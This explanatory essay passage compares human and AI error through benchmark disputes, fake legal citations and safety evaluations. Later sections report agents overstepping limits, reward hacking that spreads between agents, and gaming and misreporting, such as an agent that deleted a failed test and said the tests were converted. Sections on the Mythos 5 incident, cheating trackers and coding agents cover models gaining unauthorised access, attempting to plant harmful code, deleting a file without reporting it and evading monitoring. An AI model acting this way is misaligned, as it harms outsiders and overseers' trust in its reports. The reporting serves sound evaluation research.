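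Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 265 doctors, about half of them radiologists, chest X-rays along with advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Unlike the participants in the experiments on algorithm appreciation, the radiologists rated advice with the AI label as lower in quality. Yet wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse whichever label it had. Survey answers about AI, such as those the Danish staff gave, may therefore be a poor guide to how much doctors will rely on it when reading an X-ray.

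## Research papers on what AI models cannot do

Doctors and drivers usually judge one particular machine, while broader ideas about what AI cannot do often come from research papers. Researchers should be better guides than news editors, because they report how many questions they asked as well as how many the machine got wrong. Readers can still underestimate machines if the system in the paper is years out of date, if people have not taken the same test, or if the researchers picked the questions because a machine had got them wrong.

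### Old failures and new systems

Some researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, had seen so many exaggerated claims about their field that they had become too quick to stress its failures. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who worked in the field at New York University, called this habit "underclaiming", which means making research claims that present AI systems as less capable than they are.

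One of Bowman's examples concerns SQuAD, a test in which a program reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017, Jia and Liang wrote a simple program that altered the passages in ways that fooled the best systems at the time but not people. Bowman compared their results with later ones. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give some credit for partly correct answers.

| System | Year | Original passages | Altered passages (harder set) | Altered passages (easier set) |
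|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the harder set, the gap to a perfect score shrank from 61 points to 31 in two years. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the harder set of altered passages than on the original passages, so a writer in 2020 could fairly have said that altered passages confuse these systems. But it was a mistake to imply that they were as easily confused as the systems of 2017.

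Researchers need time to work out a system's weaknesses, and by then a better system has often replaced it. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from the analysis sessions of a 2021 conference, all about BERT-type language models. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, the median was two years.

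Bowman thought such delays could be justified, since careful analysis takes time and researchers want to be sure they can reproduce known effects. But anyone who surveys the literature will then compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of older ones. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with almost the same design, got 96 percent right. Researchers could have repeated most of their BERT experiments on DeBERTa with few changes.

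A delay of three years would matter even more today. In late July 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues finished collecting questions for the new test they present in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). By November they were reporting results for 18 models, 16 of which had come out in the meantime.

Some writers also treat arguments about what AI can do in principle as claims about how well it performs. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepted this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the outside world, because such a system has no contact with that world. By this definition, a program could translate very well without grasping meaning, so the argument does not predict how well it will translate. Other authors nevertheless cited the argument as if it had shown faults in the performance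 of particular models. Turing's theorem can be misused in the same way, because it gives no error rate either.

Bowman did not want researchers to return to overstating their successes. He warned that hype was as real and harmful as ever, especially in company publicity and the press. He also cited a prominent 2018 research paper claiming that machine translation had reached human quality, which he thought was a severe overstatement.

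Bowman thought that playing down a system's abilities was a poor way to protect people from it. The language systems of the time showed racial and gender biases, and researchers might hope to discourage companies from using them by stressing their limitations. But a manager who can see that a system works has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Bowman also feared that people who underrate present systems will be unprepared for more capable ones.

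Bowman's main remedy is a rule that anyone who describes a machine's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the researchers designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He left successes out of the rule because a new generation of models will probably repeat the successes of the last one but may not repeat its failures. He also called for better standard tests, better forecasts of progress, and shared software for repeating an old analysis on each new model. Such software would also identify failures that persist, as chatbots' trouble with the letters in "strawberry" did.

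### When nobody tests the people

Bowman's rule covers only the machine's side of a comparison, but the philosopher Cameron Buckner was more concerned with the human side. While writing about animal research, he coined the term "anthropofabulation" for overrating people in such comparisons. Some psychologists had tested children in the laps of people they knew, and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen. They assumed that human ability did not depend on such help, so they overlooked how much easier the children's conditions were.

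In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) found the same bias in four common criticisms of deep neural networks, the layered learning systems behind most modern AI.

Critics complain that neural networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, practised on more than 100 million games, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000. Buckner replied that we undercount the examples people learn from. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, and the brain replays its experiences during sleep. Buckner put the total at tens of thousands. This narrows the gap but does not obviously close it in Go, where Lee's brain would have had to replay every game about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's practice.

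Networks also make strange mistakes about images. In a famous example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and a network that had recognised the panda became 99.3 percent confident that it was a gibbon. Networks can also confidently label patterns that look meaningless to people. Buckner cited an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, who pointed out that the networks were limited to a fixed list of labels, while people can say that a pattern looks like nothing. When people also had to choose from a list, they were good at guessing which label the network had given.

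That does not explain why the network labeled a panda a gibbon, because "panda" was on its list. For such cases Buckner relied on work by Ilyas and others, who trained networks only on altered images and found that the networks still did well on ordinary ones. The networks seem to use real patterns that people cannot see. Buckner agreed that the weakness remains a security risk, since a sticker on a stop sign could make a driverless car read it as a speed limit sign.

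Buckner responded to the complaint that nobody can see how a network reaches its decisions by arguing that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one option, then the researcher distracts them and hands them a different one. Most of them readily give reasons for choosing the option they were handed.

Critics also point to networks that earn rewards without doing the intended task. One, trained on a boat-racing game, circled endlessly to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner compared it with players of the video game *Fallout 4*, some of whom spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned them a little experience. People blame the game's designers for this and don't conclude that the players misunderstood the game.

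Buckner did not claim to have shown that networks think as people do. He left out language, reasoning about causes, and the ability to apply a skill to a very different task, and he allowed that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. His examples establish that people have the same kinds of weakness, but not that they have them to the same degree. Comparing the degree requires a human baseline.

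A human baseline is fair only if the people and the machine had the same preparation. AI researcher Andrew Lampinen reanalysed tests of nested grammar, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "the dog that the cats chase barks". The people in those tests had received training that the language models had not, so a gap between their scores could reflect the training rather than ability.

### Apple's puzzles

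A dispute over a paper from Apple was about the conditions of a test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They suspected that models had already seen the answers to many standard maths problems in training, so they used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The model had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

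Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each size of puzzle. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and fell to almost nothing beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. In two of the puzzles, the researchers gave the models a solution method to follow, but the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

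Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month that the test's design had caused the apparent collapse. (Lawsen credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, but the models still received zero for them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated the experiments with solvable puzzles, explains that a boat for three people can get at most five pairs across, while a boat for four or more can get any number across. The Apple researchers had used a boat for three in puzzles with six or more pairs.

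Lawsen's other objection was that the lists of moves were too long for some of the models, which could write at most 64,000 tokens. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model with that limit could not have listed the moves for 13 disks, however well it understood the puzzle. When Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. But Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

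The reply also had faults. An early version assumed that models had to write out the whole list again at every step, which would have used up their tokens at about seven disks and explained the collapse. Readers pointed out that models do not do this. With the corrected figures, models would run out of tokens at 12 or 13 disks, but most were failing before nine. Lawsen then suggested that models stop early by choice, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

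In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. In Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, far below any output limit, and a model that only stops early doesn't make a wrong move. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The researchers also defended their refusal to let models write programs, comparing it to a teacher who asks students to integrate by hand because she wants to find out whether they understand the method, not to learn the answer.

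Long lists of moves exaggerate small weaknesses. Suppose a solver gets 99.9 percent of moves right and its errors are independent. It will finish 255 moves without a mistake 77 percent of the time, 1,023 moves 36 percent of the time, and 4,095 moves less than 2 percent of the time. Its score falls sharply even though its accuracy per move stays the same. The models in the experiment did worse than this, and their errors were less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

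Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary language models, not with people. Their claim was about whether models reason, so they didn't need a human comparison. But a reader who takes the results as a sign of human superiority needs to know how many people could write out 255 moves without a mistake and without any disks to handle. Many would probably slip, and few of us would call that proof that they cannot reason. A patient person with a pencil might well manage the 11 moves of River Crossing with three pairs, but both of these are guesses until somebody measures them. Under Bowman's rule, anyone citing the paper today should also mention that the models date from early 2025 or before.

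### Questions that a model has already failed

An adversarially collected test set consists of questions chosen because some model got them wrong. Researchers often collect them by paying people to question the model. Any model that ever makes a mistake will score zero on a test made of its own mistakes, so the score doesn't measure how often it makes them. Bowman considered careless reports of results on these test sets a form of underclaiming.

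Suppose three models each answer 95 percent of 10,000 questions correctly, and a researcher builds a test from the 500 that model A got wrong. The other two models can score badly on this test too, depending on how similar they are to model A.

| Model | Score on all 10,000 questions | Score on A's 500 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% |
| B, which shares half of A's mistakes | 95% | 50% |
| C, whose mistakes are unrelated to A's | 95% | 95% |

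All three are equally accurate, and the right-hand column measures only how much their mistakes resemble A's. Models from different companies can be quite similar in this respect. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of people and models on published psychology experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. (Success there meant giving answers like people's, which is not always the same as being right.)

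People would do no better on a test built this way. Bowman points out that the people who write the answer keys for language tests often disagree for good reasons. A researcher could therefore collect questions on which one careful person differed from the majority, and that person would score zero on them. Bowman calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities" but leaves open whether the tests can rank models against each other.

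Even model A will score above zero if the researcher asks it the same questions again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question wrong once and right the next time. Suppose A always fails 200 of the 10,000 questions and gets another 3,000 right nine times in ten. On the first run it will miss the 200 and about 300 of the others. On a second run through those 500, it will miss the 200 again but get about 270 of the rest right, a score of about 54 percent. If the company has released a new version in the meantime, it may mistake the whole gain for an improvement in the model. In the same way, students who had an unlucky day on a test looked more overconfident than they were.

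*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 highly specialised questions, was filtered in a similar way. According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 researchers created it and removed any question that an AI answered correctly during testing. The models they used as a filter were therefore bound to score badly. Texas A&M (2026) nevertheless quotes the researcher Nguyen, who called the exam "one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence". Its questions range from ancient Palmyrene inscriptions to tiny structures in birds' bodies, so any one person would fail most of them as well. Higher scores from newer models may still be a sign of progress, but a low score does not measure the gap between machines and people.

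### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built their test from questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers started from AI blunders that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and shocking for a leading model to fail. AI mistakes get into the news for much the same reasons, so the researchers deliberately reproduced the selection that distorts the public record.

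The researchers then gave 315 questions to people. Four people answered each question, and they could use pen and paper but no calculator or internet. They answered 80 percent correctly. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person rather than the question. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty, the kind of mistake that chatbots are notorious for.

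Kelly and colleagues removed every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, then removed others with faults such as ambiguous wording or doubtful answers. This left 136 questions. They had already written four close variants of every question, for example with different names or a different layout, and they kept three for each remaining question, which made 544 questions including the originals.

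People had answered 90.8 percent of the remaining 136 questions correctly. This figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same answers to decide which questions to keep. Some of the original four people's correct answers were lucky, and four new people would get some of those questions wrong. The selection therefore favoured the people over the machines, but the best models still did better on a single try.

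| | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| People (136 original questions) | 90.8% | not measured |

A family is one question and its three variants. To pass, a model must answer each of the four correctly four times, with no mistakes in 16 answers. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent on this stricter measure. Twelve of the 18 models beat the human figure on a single try.

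Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat a question or try the variants, which they list as a limitation of the test. If people's mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8 percent of the time would get a whole family right only about 21 percent of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, so the true figure could be much higher. Without that figure, the models' 86 percent cannot support the belief that people are more reliable.

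The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4 percent of families on the strict measure. It would have passed about 70 percent if its mistakes had been scattered at random, but it fails the same few questions almost every time and is otherwise very consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

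Kelly and colleagues concede that their questions are not a fair sample of everyday requests. A model that misses 2 percent of them would presumably miss fewer of the easy questions people usually ask. They defend their selection by noting that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting the questions. However, they did use answers from the models they tested to check the questions for faults and decide which variants to drop. New models can also share the weaknesses of old ones. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although most had little trouble with the other three.

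The researchers argue for such a test on the grounds that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can do, and don't show its floor, the things it can do reliably every time. They contrast failures on simple tasks with achievements such as a gold-medal performance at the finals of an international programming contest. Nearly every model in their test solved at least one question in every family, so the models all look almost perfect if one success per family is enough. The floor matters more to a company that wants a model to process thousands of invoices unsupervised, because one misread figure can cause errors in everything that follows.

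About 73 percent of the wrong answers on the test came from misreading pictures, for instance by miscounting objects or mistaking where an arrow points. Letting a model reason for longer hardly helped with these errors. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on questions about images.

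People had the opposite difficulties. On the original 315 questions, they did worst on the mathematical and rule-following ones, at 76 percent, and best on the ones about images, at 84 percent. Users who project human abilities onto these models would therefore trust them too much on some tasks and too little on others. A warehouse manager who has seen a model do difficult sums might trust it to count the boxes in a photograph, and another who has seen it miscount the boxes might not trust it with the sums.

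## Fabricated court citations: when singled-out failures are good evidence

A lawyer who has seen a chatbot draft a good contract might trust it to find court rulings as well. In 2023, two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for research to oppose the dismissal of their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their brief cited at least six nonexistent court decisions, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also made up.

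Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel as saying that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for the error and partly because they had defended it, and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake ruling.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* showed automation bias by trusting a machine too much, although people cite the case to show that machines are unreliable. Every similar case involves the same human failure, because somebody filed the machine's work without checking it.

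### How the lists are compiled

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the largest collection of such cases. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models present as fact, were a problem for the courts. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from rulings. By 23 November 2026 he had collected 2,334.

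Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. In one entry, from two months before the *Mata* ruling, Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer for filing a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

A fake citation reaches Charlotin's list only if the person filing it fails to notice it, an opponent or a judge looks it up, the judge mentions it in a written decision, and Charlotin can find that decision. The list therefore misses fakes in cases that settle early, fakes that a judge ignores, and fakes in letters and legal advice that never reach a court. Willison (2025) stressed that the list covers people who were caught, a smaller group than people who used AI. Its coverage is also strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.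 When the software vendor Vaquill checked the list in October 2026, about two thirds of its 2,184 cases were American.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. But cases take time to reach the list. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October. By late November it held 2,334, of which 2,217 dated from before October, so at least 33 older cases were added in those six weeks. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow, and some of the decline may disappear.

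Matthew Lee, a British barrister, keeps a list of such cases in the United Kingdom. When it reached 100 entries in October 2026, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classified 64 as involving people representing themselves, 18 as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. He warned that these figures do not show which group makes more errors, because people representing themselves may file more documents in the tribunals he covers or use AI more often. His list also mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and he notes that inclusion does not prove that anyone used AI.

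### Why nobody can calculate a rate

We can't calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with the help of AI. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96 percent of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. But the survey didn't count court filings, and most of the people in Charlotin's cases are not lawyers.

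The possible rates differ widely. If people have used AI to write a million filings, and one in ten of those with fake material has reached Charlotin's list, then about 2.3 percent of AI-assisted filings contained fakes. If they have used it to write 50 million, and every filing with fakes has reached the list, the share is about 0.005 percent, or 500 times lower. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

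Researchers can calculate a hallucination rate by testing the tools directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. These tools look up real documents before they answer, which should make invention less likely. The rates apply to the tools' answers rather than to court filings, since a careful lawyer checks an answer before using it. The tools have probably improved since the study.

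A lawyer can decide whether to check citations without knowing exactly how often they are fabricated. Suppose checking a brief costs $50 of a lawyer's time and an undetected fake costs $5,000, the fine in *Mata*. Checking saves money on average if the chance that the brief contains a fake is above 1 percent. A lawyer who started checking every citation after reading about *Mata* had learned the right lesson from a single case. Willison had expected the publicity to lead many lawyers to do the same, but later called that assumption naive.

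### Human mistakes in citations

There is little evidence on how often lawyers get citations wrong without AI. Charlotin notes that his database does not track all fake citations, so it can't supply a human baseline. The lack of a record does not mean that lawyers make few mistakes, because errors can go unrecorded. The newspapers that Scott Maier studied, for example, corrected very few of theirs.

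Human mistakes are usually different. A lawyer may give the wrong page number, misquote a judge, or claim that a ruling supports more than it does, but a reader who looks up the citation will normally find a real case. A language model can invent a whole case, including the parties, the court and the reasoning. Models also make the more familiar kind of mistake. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* records ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law.

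Invented cases are also easier to catch than misrepresented ones. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that a brief misrepresents it. A much larger share of inventions is therefore probably reported, which would make AI look worse in the record even if lawyers misused just as many precedents as AI invented.

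Sometimes nobody knows whether a person or an AI made up a citation. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but denied having used generative AI for that part of the brief. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without settling the question. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI incidents run by the company Axis Intelligence listed the case as one of 48 incidents and named generative AI as the system involved. Her denial doesn't prove that no AI was involved, but if she made the mistake herself, the tracker has recorded a human error as an AI failure.

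### What a single failure can prove

*Mata* can still be good evidence. A singled-out failure is poor evidence of how often a system fails, but frequency is not always what people need to know.

If a company claims that its system never invents cases, one confirmed invention refutes the claim, however it was found. *State v. Smith* could not refute such a claim, because nobody has established that a machine was responsible. The claim must also be one that somebody actually makes. A system that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly fail at least once in ten million, so a single failure by a popular chatbot shows almost nothing except that it is not perfect.

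One failure can also reveal a kind of harm that people thought impossible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. One incident was enough to show that the tests were not sealed off from the internet.

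Anthropic then looked for more. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in transcripts it had overlooked. Finally, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

The incidents could be described as three in 141,000 or four in 481 million. The first rate is about 2,500 times the second, though both come from the same company's search for the same behaviour. The larger denominator helps show that Anthropic did not overlook many similar incidents. But it is a poor guide to how Claude behaves when it has a chance to do harm, because Claude probably had no such chance in most of those transcripts.

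### Faults that every copy shares

*Mata* was a good reason to expect similar mistakes elsewhere, unlike one lawyer's misreading of a precedent, because every ChatGPT user had access to the same models, much as every Cruise car ran the same software. Courts around the world have since encountered fabricated citations.

Shared faults also make a second check less useful. Suppose a program and each of two clerks misread one form in a hundred. If the clerks' mistakes are independent, both will misread the same form only once in 10,000 forms. A second copy of the program that misreads exactly the same forms will catch none of the first copy's mistakes, so one form in a hundred still goes wrong, even though the program is as accurate as each clerk.

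Real AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, are not such exact copies, since a model may act differently on each run, but they can pick up faults from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check, in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. The cheat still spread after an AI reviewer rejected it, with 34 percent of agents cheating.

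Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. People copy cheating from colleagues too, and the experiments involved only AI agents, so they can't show whether people or AI do it more.

### When a rare failure costs more

Some mistakes cost far more than others, and an error rate doesn't reflect the difference. Suppose a person makes a $100 mistake in one task out of 100, and a machine makes a $1 million mistake in one task out of 10,000. The person makes mistakes a hundred times as often, but they cost an average of $1 per task, while the machine's cost $100. A manager who compared only the error rates would choose the machine and lose money.

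Collections of incidents can help identify serious failures, but they can't show how common those failures are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public posts by users whose AI agents misbehaved. A language model rated 1,468 of the reports negligible and 121 severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. The site describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events".

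The 121 severe cases make up 3.4 percent of the reports, but probably a smaller share of all failures, because few people post about a slip that did no damage. If even some of the accounts are accurate, a company can still use them to decide what an agent should never be able to do without permission. To conclude that people would have done better, the company would also need to know how often its own staff destroy files.

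### Replaying an incident

When an incident happens in a test, the total number of runs is known. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

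According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent) were of this kind, compared with one run in 79 for the other models. But all the runs used the same challenge, so something peculiar to it could have caused the behaviour.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 varied scenarios that resembled the incident. The scenarios were simulated, so the models could not harm anyone. The researchers counted how often each of eight models attempted the final, harmful step against an outsider.

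| Model | Runs that reached the final step |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The July incident was therefore good evidence about Mythos 5, which behaved the same way in most of the new scenarios. It was poor evidence about AI models in general, because Opus 5.5 behaved very differently, at least in these tests.

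The percentages don't measure how often the models do this in ordinary use, because each scenario was a hacking challenge that began with an account of earlier failed attempts, and the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Some models also suspected that the situation was artificial. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results were fabricated, so it might behave better when it believes that real people are involved. The newer Claude models often suspected that the researchers were testing their conduct, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs.

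Järviniemi and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with people. A human baseline would require hiring security professionals to attempt the same challenges under the same instructions. Probably very few of them would attack a stranger's project to solve an exercise, if only because doing so is a crime and could end their careers. This is a guess, though a fairly safe one, so the belief that people would do better is probably right here.

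### Counting how often agents cheat

Milder misconduct is harder to judge. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Each of 20 models is scored by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

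The scores run from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A viral story about either model would not show this difference, since both sometimes cheat. Small gaps between scores mean less because the margins of error can be wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but Faisal reports a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

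The 25 scenarios are still a selection, and results can vary greatly with the tasks and how researchers look for cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of the runs that had passed. Two earlier audits had found it in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. Part of the difference arises because the 0.3 percent figure is a share of all logs, not of successful runs. Instructions also affected the rate, which fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when Kouremetis warned the models in the strongest terms not to cheat.

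Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that petty cheating is a warning about how a model may behave in more serious settings. People reason this way about each other, and applying it to a machine could be human projection. Faisal mentions some evidence for the argument, though, in research published by Anthropic in August 2026. Models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

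Data from real work avoid the problem of artificial tasks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Agents seriously overstated their success in around 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2 percent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the tests had been converted. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research group's own work, so they may not represent all users.

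Programmers also delete awkward tests and tell their managers that the work is finished. Neither Gray Swan's ranking nor Zhang's rates include human programmers, so a manager can use them to compare agents with each other but not with an employee. If people cheated in 5 percent of runs on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, they would do better than most of the ranked models but worse than the best one.

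## How to compare human and machine error fairly

Few public records of AI failures also cover people who do the same work, so a manager choosing between a program and an employee must usually measure both. Psychologists and AI researchers have published a lot of advice on how to do that. Most of it would help an insurance company choose whether a program or its clerks should decide claims.

### Stating the claim

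Nobody can test the statement that machines make stupid mistakes without specifying the machine, the task and the people to compare it with. For example, an insurer can test whether a particular program decides more of its claims wrongly than its clerks do.

A fair comparison distinguishes what a system does from what it is able to do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes this distinction from linguistics, where competence is what a system knows and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on something, so they know something about gravity that their clumsiness with toys doesn't show.

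Firestone suggests three ways to test whether a machine's odd mistake reflects a missing ability. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, give people one of the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. One team put a model of the human retina in front of several image-recognition networks, then altered a photograph of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog. People who glimpsed the altered photograph also tended to see a dog. The limits of human eyes may therefore partly explain why some pictures fool only networks, such as the altered photograph of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon.

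Some failures remain after such checks. Another team trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still did no better than chance after a million. Firestone concluded that this difference was real, at least for networks of that older design.

Psychologists are interested in competence, as was Lucas, who was arguing about what a mind can do in principle. The insurer needs to know about performance, because when a tired clerk refuses a valid claim, the customer goes unpaid even if the clerk knows how to assess claims correctly.

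### Drawing the tasks

The insurer should draw its test claims at random from all the claims it receives. This avoids the bias that arises when news editors pick strange failures or researchers collect questions that a model got wrong. New claims are better than old ones, because the old ones may have been in the program's training data. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recommends keeping test questions private for this reason and having an independent party check them.

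Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind were designing a test of general intelligence, so they wanted tasks of widely varying difficulty that cover ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. They added that such a test can't replace a trial of the system in the job it will do.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to give people and machines matching tasks. They also say it can help to leave out tasks that people may find too difficult or frustrating, because discouraged participants stop trying. That makes sense in a psychology experiment, but an insurer that did this when comparing its clerks with a machine would leave out the claims they are most likely to get wrong, which would make the clerks look better than they are.

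### Giving both sides the same conditions

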